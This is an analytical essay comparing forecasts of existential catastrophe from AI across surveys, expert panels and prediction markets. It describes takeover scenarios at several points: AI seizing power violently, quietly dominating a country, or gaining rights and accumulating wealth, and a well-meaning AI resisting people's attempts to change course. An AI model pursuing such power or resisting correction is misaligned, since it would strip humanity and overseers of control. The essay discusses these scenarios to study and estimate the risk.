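In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, a reader called Ryan objected that the study's main question misses most of what worries people about AI takeover. Ryan guessed that the outcomes it covers, extinction and unrecoverable collapse, make up only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes a takeover could bring. Ryan argued that an economy run by AI would probably grow enormously instead of collapsing, and that whoever held power would probably keep some people alive.

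Ryan gave several examples. AI systems might seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions of people or more, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large population. They might gain control of an AI company, partner with a powerful country, and slowly come to dominate it. Mass killing would never be useful to them in that case, because at first it would offend human allies they needed, and later they would be too strong to need it. They might also win legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy, and end up with nearly all the wealth and power.

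Ryan counts the peaceful versions as existential catastrophes because humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Ryan accepts that people may disagree about how bad these versions are, because everyone now alive could still live a full and comfortable life.

The institute replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's. After several interviews with experts, the organisers still couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether a permanent dystopia had occurred. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the problem. The forecasts give this some support, since the concerned group's median was 20% even on the narrow definition.

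The eleven outcomes do not solve Ryan's problem, because they are defined by population and well-being and not by who is in charge. A peaceful AI takeover that kept people very comfortable would count as the best outcome in the table. So would a violent takeover that killed two billion people, if the survivors were happy enough. The sceptics' medians for the two acceptable levels of well-being add up to 39%, and an unknown part of that could be futures Ryan would call catastrophes.

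If Ryan's ratio of one to four held for the sceptics, their 0.12% would rise only to about 0.5%. But the right ratio for them could be much larger, because several of their arguments give good reasons to doubt that AI would exterminate people without giving any reason to think that people would stay in charge. Flint, one of the sceptics, asked why people assumed relentless hostility when AI might prefer subjugation or "uneven cooperation". Blake thought violence had serious drawbacks and pointed out that "one need not defeat humanity to use it".

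Forecasters would have to address this question if the survey asked about takeover separately. Growiec and Prettner do separate it, dividing possible futures by whether transformative AI arrives, then whether it takes over, and then whether its goals match humanity's. They also allow that a takeover by well-meaning AI could end badly. For example, very rapid growth might cause severe climate change, and the AI might resist people's attempts to change course.

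### Five worlds

Computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post from April 2023, gave names to five possible futures:

- In AI-Fizzle, AI runs out of steam, or costs too much to be worth using for most jobs.
- In Futurama, AI changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It remains a tool, and does much more good than harm.
- AI-Dystopia has the same technology as Futurama, but the results are mass surveillance, job losses and the enrichment of a tiny elite.
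- In Singularia, AI improves itself far beyond human abilities and treats people as a benevolent god would.
- In Paperclipalypse, AI becomes equally powerful but is hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

The post gives no probabilities. Aaronson and Barak describe the worlds as extreme cases, and accept that the real future may be a mixture of them or may move from one to another. They add that some people might call the same future Futurama and others AI-Dystopia.

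Users of forecasting sites have since estimated the probability of each of the five worlds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) is about 2050 and had 245 forecasters by October 2025. On Manifold, a prediction site where people bet with play money, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* runs to 2150 and had 77 traders in December 2025.

| World | Metaculus, for 2050 | Manifold, for 2150 |
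|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 29.9% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 26.3% | 9% |
| Singularia | 18.3% | 38% |
| AI-Fizzle | below 18.3% | 10% |
| Paperclipalypse | below 18.3% | 7% |

If the five Metaculus forecasts add up to 100%, AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse share the remaining 25.5%. Neither was in the top three, so Paperclipalypse must have been between about 7% and 18%. That is far above the sceptics' estimates for extinction, even though the Metaculus deadline is 50 years earlier.

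These numbers deserve little weight, though. Another Manifold market on the same five worlds, *Which AI future will we get?*, had Paperclipalypse at 9% after 55 people had traded and at 30% after 69 had. Its creator calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use its own probabilities as a guide when settling it, so traders are partly betting on what other traders will believe.

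The five worlds also leave out some of the futures that the sceptics described. The physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where to find the world in which everyone becomes a cyborg. Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers being a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. Collapse followed by recovery also has no obvious place among the five.

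Ryan's peaceful takeover would often count as Singularia, where people live in abundance but AI holds the power. On that reading, the 38% on Manifold is the estimated probability that AI will take over and treat people well.

### Reasons it might turn out well

Cappelen and colleagues divide the good futures by what saves humanity. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, powerful AI could have goals that keep it from destroying people, or people could reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy them. Destruction requires all four protections to fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four failure probabilities, much as Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, the risk is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

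Cappelen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to give every protection a 90% chance of working, and they put the risk at 5% or more. The sceptics' overall estimate is 0.12%. Their medians give about a 30% chance that powerful AI won't exist by 2100 or won't be in wide use. If those futures carried no risk, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in the other 70% would have to be about 99.8% to match the overall estimate.

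That doesn't have to mean extreme confidence in the last two protections. The survey's "powerful AI" might be far from capable of destroying humanity. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone was physically difficult, and their forecasts covered 77 years, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand. The two sets of numbers also refer to different events, since Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if people lose all meaningful choice, but not if AI rules over them and leaves them free in their personal lives.

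The traders in a larger Manifold market mostly expect that if things go well, it will be because alignment turns out to be manageable. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* had 559 traders and lists fifteen possible reasons written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, along with a few other options. These were the leading prices in March 2026:

| If the outcome is okay, the reason is that | Price |
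|---|---|
| Training AI on human data and rewarding kindness simply works | 17% |
| Alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts | 15% |
| AI systems successfully do the alignment research | 13% |
| A new kind of AI replaces deep learning and is much easier to align | 9% |
| Progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem safely | 8% |
| Something happens that the list leaves out | 8% |
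| The world delays powerful AI until people can enhance themselves | 7% |

The top three add up to 45%. A balance of power among competing AI systems, one of the best arguments in the 2023 debate, had only 1.3%. These prices are all conditional on a good outcome, so they don't measure how likely one is, and someone who thought humanity was almost certainly doomed could agree with all of them.

The market also sets a high standard for "okay". Existing people must not die or suffer any other awful fate, and the future must achieve at least 20% of the value that the best possible use of superhuman AI could have produced. A commenter in *Manifold If okay AGI why*, a discussion of the market, asked why 20% should be okay when 0.00002% isn't, given how much the universe has to share. An AI that let humanity live comfortably but kept the rest of the galaxy would fail this test, although it might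 produce the best of the eleven outcomes in the 2023 survey. A future in which AI remains a modest tool, which the sceptics consider most likely, might also fail.

Yudkowsky warns readers not to be impressed by the length of the list, because each of the fifteen stories is another chance to overestimate a probability, as is each item in a long list of routes to disaster. One of the extra options, a joke about this mistake, was trading at 3%. The same mistake may have affected the eleven-outcome survey, where six of the options describe severe harm. Some of the sceptics' 7.6% could come from assigning a small probability to each of those six.

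### How the worried divide the bad futures

People who take the risk seriously also disagree about what would go wrong. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

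- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Many systems learn to seek influence by accident, and people permanently lose control to them.
- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence over the future.
- AI developments make a war between humans far worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The researchers disagreed a lot despite the similar medians for the five. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher, while most researchers gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Their confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about fair dice).

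The scenario of a single system rapidly taking over had been studied far more than the others, but 69% of the researchers believed in it less than they had in their first year in the field. Traders in a more recent Manifold market also seem to think a slow route is more likely. Kendiukhov reports in *AI Doom Markets* that the leading answer to how AI would kill everyone was a gradual monopolisation of resources, ahead of an engineered pandemic.

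This disagreement gives sceptics some reason to think that nobody has a convincing account of the danger, especially as many of the "other" scenarios had never appeared in any public write-up. But it also limits how much refuting any one account would lower the estimated risk. If someone puts the total risk at 10% and attributes one-eighth of it to the sudden takeover, proving that scenario impossible would lower the total only to about 9%.

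The survey's broad definition of catastrophe covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that this would include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, even if no such AI had ever existed. Clarke and his co-authors had meant to include such cases but admitted that they should have said so in the instructions. They didn't know how many researchers had read the question that way.

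## Surveys and expert panels

Clarke and his co-authors surveyed people who had chosen to work on AI safety or governance. Larger surveys cover people who build AI, or experts from many professions. The two best-known medians from these larger surveys are both 5%, though for different events. This figure falls between the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% in the 2023 debate.

### Five outcomes for humanity

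In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey that became a model for later ones. They asked four groups of AI specialists to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average probability given to the worst outcome was 18% among all 170 people who replied, 24% among those who had attended conferences on AGI, and 8% among the most cited AI researchers.

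AI Impacts, the research group for which Katja Grace wrote her counterarguments, put a similar question to AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading AI venues. The question told them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Both this assumption and the lack of a deadline should push the answers up.

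About 42% of the researchers in this survey put the probability of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or more and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Among the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Each researcher also answered one of three questions that asked about extinction more directly. All three counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well.

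| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine. The 100-year limit made little difference to the mean. Either the researchers expected nearly all of the danger to come within a century, unlike the sceptics in the 2023 debate, or they paid little attention to the limit.

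Some of the researchers' other answers resemble the sceptics' reasons, although the survey didn't ask them to explain their estimates. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. The researchers also expected AI to improve fairly slowly after it matched people. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence and 60% thirty years after it.

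The surveys don't show clearly whether researchers were becoming more or less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, but the mean for extinction through AI advances rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. By January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an FAQ about the survey's methods, but no results from a later survey. The 5% figure that people still quote therefore dates from autumn 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release.

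### Whether sceptics know the arguments

In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Field, by contrast, investigated whether experts who dismiss the risk are unfamiliar with the case for it.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field also did the study. Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, then rated their agreement with nine statements about AI on a five-point scale.

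Many respondents didn't know the safety terms. For example, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals give a system a reason to seek power) or had heard only the name. But 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a central idea in machine learning theory, so not knowing a specialised term is weak evidence about general competence.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. Differences on some other statements look larger. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

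Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The causation could also run the other way, because people who fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between familiarity and concern is weak, and the small group of safety researchers could produce most of it even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. They know the terms because of their job, which they may have chosen because they were worried. They averaged 1.57 out of 5 for agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry.

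The study included an experiment that could have helped separate these explanations. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why machines may do what people ask for rather than what they want. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Views barely changed, whichever text people read. However, only 87 people stayed until the final part, about 22 per text, and reading for under five minutes is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

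The 2023 debate is better evidence that ignorance can't explain all low estimates, because its sceptics learned the main arguments and barely changed their forecasts. Familiarity also wouldn't show who is right. In Field's sample, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, and a sceptic could cite that as evidence that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work.

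Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements and did not ask for probabilities, so "overstated" may mean different things to different people. 43% of the sample agreed that people overstate the risks, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and regularly hears claims of 50% could easily hold both views.

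### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people for forecasts repeatedly, so changes in their answers are less likely to come from a change in who replied. Murphy and colleagues began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer many of the same questions. The panel is due to run for three years, according to *Introducing LEAP*. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's effect on society by 2040, and published the panel's updated timelines for AGI.

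The panel's experts consider AI important. Their early median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about five times the highest estimate Narayanan and Kapoor cite for August 2024.

In the survey's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the experts forecast the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at the 10% threshold, first without any assumption about AI progress and then under two scenarios set in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

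| Experts' median for an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, forecasters can't base a low estimate on the expectation that AI will stall. The scenario is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it includes physical tasks, and it leaves 70 years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could occur. The median expert still gave a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe at the 10% threshold.

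The slow scenario describes AI in 2030, so AGI could still arrive ten years later. The difference between 2% and 10% is therefore an estimate of how much more dangerous the century looks if AI advances quickly in the next few years, not how much danger AGI adds. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that the comparison partly identifies the extra risk from rapid progress. An expert told to assume rapid progress may also infer other things, such as fiercer competition between companies, and raise the estimate because of them.

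The medians are not exactly consistent with one another. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the estimate that assumes neither would be an average of the estimates for slow and rapid progress, weighted by the probability of each. The medians for 2030 and 2050 imply about a 25% chance of rapid progress and those for 2100 imply 38%, but all three dates should give the same chance because the scenarios describe AI in a single year. Every expert could still have been consistent, because medians need not average this way and progress could fall between the two scenarios.

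In the rapid scenario, the experts expected half of the century's risk to come by 2050. That works out to about two percentage points a decade between 2030 and 2050 and one point a decade afterwards. The XPT's superforecasters, few of whom expected such capable AI by 2030, had expected nearly all of the extinction risk to come after 2050.

The experts also forecast the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, their median was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, the share was about 30%. Dividing the 2% for AI by this share gives a total of nearly 7%. That leaves about 5% for other causes in either scenario, so AI accounts for most of the extra risk in the rapid scenario. Some forecasters objected to separating AI from other causes, because they expected AI to play a part in nearly every kind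 of catastrophe. Others treated the main non-AI threats as large risks in their own right.

### Expecting harm but not catastrophe

In their rationales, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some forecasters expected smaller events to lead to protective laws first.

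The panel's superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to a smaller AI-driven event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. Superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe in earlier studies therefore can't come from a general belief that AI is harmless.

Any catastrophe at the 10% threshold would also count as one of these smaller events. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the chance of a deadly or very costly AI event at 62%, which suggests that they expect only about one in thirty of the futures with such an event by 2050 to include a catastrophe. As causes, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These causes help explain the difference, because a failed power grid or a hacked hospital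 network could easily kill 50 people, but killing 800 million would take a very different kind of failure.

Governments may act before the warnings come. If such an event happens by 2050, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying by the 62% chance that it happens by 2050 gives overall chances of about 15% and 31%. The experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Many of them must expect governments to respond to what AI can do, without waiting for a disaster.

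Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria because Anthropic had already released the models. It supports the view that governments will intervene, but restricting access to a product does little about a dangerous system that its developer uses internally. Forecasters who expected a later restriction thought companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

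The panel was more pessimistic about some political harms. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters with higher estimates argued that AI would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. The assumed speed of progress affected forecasts of ordinary crime less than forecasts of catastrophe. The experts expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. Their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario. Criminals can already do a lot with present systems, but killing hundreds of millions of people would probably require abilities that AI has only in the rapid scenario.

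### A Delphi panel with a lower threshold

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) appears to contradict LEAP. It reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations continue their existing practices and add no new protections. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

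The study used the Delphi method, which collects judgements in several rounds. Each expert first rates the risks anonymously, then sees how others reasoned and can revise their ratings. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, this reduces the pressure to conform, because nobody has to contradict a well-known colleague in public. The experts came from 37 countries and completed three rounds in late 2025. They included academics, staff of government AI safety institutes, policymakers and people who manage AI risks at banks and other large companies.

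The experts still disagreed about which risks matter most after sharing their reasons. When the organisers asked each expert for their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists.

For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of the top level: more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires about 800 times as many deaths. In the MIT study, an AI failure that killed no one could qualify as catastrophic if it caused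 as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, which cost more than $100 billion.

The low threshold explains how false or misleading information could have a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, the figure Axios reports. False information could plausibly cost $100 billion or do lasting damage to democracy, though it is hard to see it killing 800 million people in five years. In a scenario where organisations adopt cost-effective protections, the experts still put five risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. At least two of these, inequality and centralised power, would do most of their damage without mass killing.

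LEAP's question about smaller events allows a closer comparison, because it also uses a $100 billion threshold for damage. The experts' answers implied about a 15% chance of such an event by 2031, similar to the MIT panel's estimates for many single risks. The comparison is still rough, because LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, which makes it more likely, but excludes damage to democracy and privacy, which has the opposite effect.

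Even so, the threshold doesn't explain the whole difference. Each MIT figure covers a single risk, and the chance that at least one of the 24 causes a catastrophe must be higher. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing one and were independent, the combined chance would be 85%. The actual figure should be lower because the risks overlap heavily. Competition between developers, for example, is dangerous mainly because it makes other failures more likely. But the combined chance can't be below the highest single figure, which is about 20%, and LEAP's experts gave only 15% to an event with a far lower death toll.

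The way the MIT study collected and combined its answers probably raised its figures. They are means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP's are medians. Answers to the AI Impacts question about extinction through AI advances, for example, had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Asking experts to divide their probability among five levels of severity may also have raised the figures. An expert with no idea how bad a risk would be might spread the probability evenly, which puts 20% on "catastrophic" without any specific reason to expect a catastrophe. According to IDM, the experts spread their probability over both the middle levels and the top one.

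The MIT AI Risk Initiative points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. That conclusion is reasonable for losses of this size, even without any risk of extinction. A forecaster can therefore accept all the MIT figures and still put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2030 at 0.3%.

### Who responds

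Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, and Field's response rate was about 10%. Grace and colleagues describe 15% as typical for a large expert survey, but the bias from nonresponse could still be large. Respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome made up 38% of the sample but only about 6% of everyone contacted. The true share among everyone contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have given lower answers, to about 91%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

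Neither extreme is plausible, but the direction of the bias is uncertain. People who worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about it, as Field suspects for his own survey, but some sceptics may welcome a chance to correct what they see as hype. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, with no notable effect on the results. That suggests the choice of venues mattered little, but it doesn't show what non-respondents thought.

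AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher estimates. As with Field's correlation, this could mean that thinking about the risk makes people take it more seriously, or that people who already take it seriously spend more time thinking about it.

Choosing a panel doesn't avoid the problem, because the choice of experts can affect the estimate just as much. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Four years later, after AI had advanced enormously, LEAP's experts gave 5% for the same death toll and deadline. Even assuming rapid progress, they gave only 10%. A difference between the panels is a more likely explanation than experts becoming more optimistic. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP's organisers set out to cover industry, academia and policy more broadly.

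Some surveys don't ask for probabilities. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The existential threat did not dominate their answers. But a person's greatest worry is often the harm they think most likely, or one they already see happening. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still answer "misinformation". In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same sample gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 5%.

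Researchers can seem more alarmed when they are asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, AI Impacts had asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The two surveys can't show exactly how much opinion has moved, because they asked different questions. Researchers may also favour slowing down while thinking catastrophe unlikely, since even a small chance of hundreds of millions of deaths may be reason enough.

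## Forecasting platforms, independent teams and AI forecasters

Forecasting sites can keep a question open for decades and let people revise their answers whenever they like, while surveys and panels collect opinions at times their organisers choose. Metaculus, where forecasters earn points instead of money, has had a question about human extinction open since 2017.

### Linked questions on Metaculus

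By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered jzima's Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), and their combined forecast was 1%. In January 2025, when the combined forecast was also 1%, forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle range of forecasts running from 0.1% to 8%.

A set of linked questions breaks the subject into steps, much as Carlsmith's premises do. It starts with Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which counts a fall from any cause, but only if it happens within five years. Other questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* cover whether AI would be the cause, and whether an AI catastrophe would then kill nearly everyone. The recent values for these questions come from slightly different dates.

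| Question | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% or more within five years, by 2100 | 33% | October 2025 |
| If a global catastrophe happens, an AI failure is the cause | 25% | June 2026 |
| If an AI catastrophe happens, population falls by 95% or more | 22% | August 2025 |
| If population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | October 2025 |
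| Extinction before 2100, from any cause | 1% | October 2025 |

Multiplying the top two rows gives about 8% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, which is between the estimates of LEAP's experts and the XPT's AI experts. Multiplying by the third row as well gives 1.8% for near-extinction caused by AI, and multiplying by the fourth gives 0.4% for complete extinction. The 0.4% is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction from all causes combined.

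The answers used to be much less consistent. At one time the extinction question stood at about 0.3%, while the series implied about a 12% chance of losing 95% of the population. Both could be right only if about one in forty near-extinctions became complete. Forecasters who were later asked for that proportion directly put it at more than one in five. As in the AI Impacts survey, though, different people answered each question.

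The improvement may be partly luck. In October 2024, with 226 forecasters, Tamay's question on whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people stood at 68%. With the other questions' values at that time, the chain implied a 7.5% chance of near-extinction by AI, four times the present figure. When the question had 241 forecasters on Metaculus, it stood at 45%, with a middle range from 13% to 86%. The median can move a long way when forecasters are this divided and few are in the middle.

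Metaculus also calculates forecasts that give more weight to people with better records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, listed these forecasts in September 2023. The forecast chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 was 6.16%, and the chance of it causing near-extinction was 3.39%, both about double the June 2022 values. The corresponding figures for nuclear war were 2.86% and 0.06%. So these forecasters thought an AI catastrophe would probably kill nearly everyone, while a nuclear one almost certainly would not. Near-extinction could still leave 400 million survivors, so the forecasts are compatible with the argument that people in remote places would be hard to kill.

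Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* assumes that AGI arrives. In October 2024, it had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% from 70 forecasters. A group would produce roughly those figures if seven in eight people said 1% and the rest said 98%. The median is hard to reconcile with the 1% for the whole century. If AGI is likely before 2100, the risk in the five years after it arrives would account for most of that 1%, leaving little for later decades or other causes.

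### Points that only survivors can collect

Nobody can score a forecast after extinction, so forecasters who want points do best by giving the lowest possible probability of extinction, whatever they believe. Under logarithmic scoring, if humanity survives, a forecast of 10% scores ln(0.9), or −0.105, a forecast of 1% scores −0.010, and a forecast of 0.1% scores −0.001.

A Metaculus user half-jokingly pointed this out. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader worried that other forecasters took the advice seriously, or were flippant about these questions for other reasons. Another replied that almost nobody could expect to benefit. This reader guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a typical user had a 1% chance of being alive then, and that a surviving user had a 15% chance of still caring. Together these give a typical user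 about a one in 10,000 chance of benefiting, so even a slight wish to be accurate should matter more than the points.

The reply is convincing for 2100, but it means that the points give people no reason to think hard either. It also weakens as the deadline gets closer, as its author accepted. A forecaster who expects AGI in the 2030s could easily live to collect points on the five-year question, so the incentive to answer too low is more serious there.

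### Samotsvety

Not all forecasters with strong records give low estimates. In September 2022, the forecasting team Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before the kind of AI Carlsmith described. The team's founders had recruited mostly people with very strong records on public forecasting sites, including a few superforecasters.

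Eleven team members answered. The team dropped the highest and lowest forecasts on each question and combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds. Individual forecasts for takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Sempere and Molly Hickman were among the eleven, so the team included people who are not known for very high estimates.

The question is much broader than extinction, since AI could take over and leave people alive. In the discussion of the 2023 debate, Ryan guessed that extinction and unrecoverable collapse made up a quarter of the bad outcomes. If so, the 25% would shrink to about 6%, which is still about 16 times the XPT superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI.

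Almost all of Samotsvety's members gave at least a 5% chance to power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070, while Good Judgment's superforecasters settled on 1%. Different source material can't explain the gap, because both groups reviewed Carlsmith's report. Samotsvety's members discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, though some only skimmed it or watched a presentation.

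The two groups also answered similar questions for the FTX-backed funders. The middle column covers the five members of Samotsvety who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

| | Samotsvety | Five less connected members | Good Judgment's superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within about 20 years | 32% | 26% | 12% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 6% |

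Samotsvety expected AGI sooner than the superforecasters did and thought it much more dangerous. The two groups answered slightly different questions about catastrophe, since Samotsvety's covered any existential catastrophe caused by AI, while the superforecasters' covered loss of control by 2200. Still, a fund manager who deferred to Samotsvety would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who deferred to the superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate was below the lower threshold for Beckstead's prize (7%), and Samotsvety's was above the upper one (35%).

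Ties to effective altruism may account for part of Samotsvety's high estimates. The five less connected members put the probability of takeover at 14%, compared with 25%. But 14% is still not a low estimate, and the lowest among all eleven people was 3%.

Samotsvety's write-up recommends giving its forecasts more weight than those of superforecasters, a recommendation its author admits may be biased. It gives little weight to Metaculus, on the grounds that the site rewards quick answers to many questions and that probably fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters have done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. This is a good reason to prefer Samotsvety to Metaculus, but not to the superforecasters, who had also studied the subject. Samotsvety's sample was also small, with eleven people, and they answered before ChatGPT was released.

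### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by AI models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

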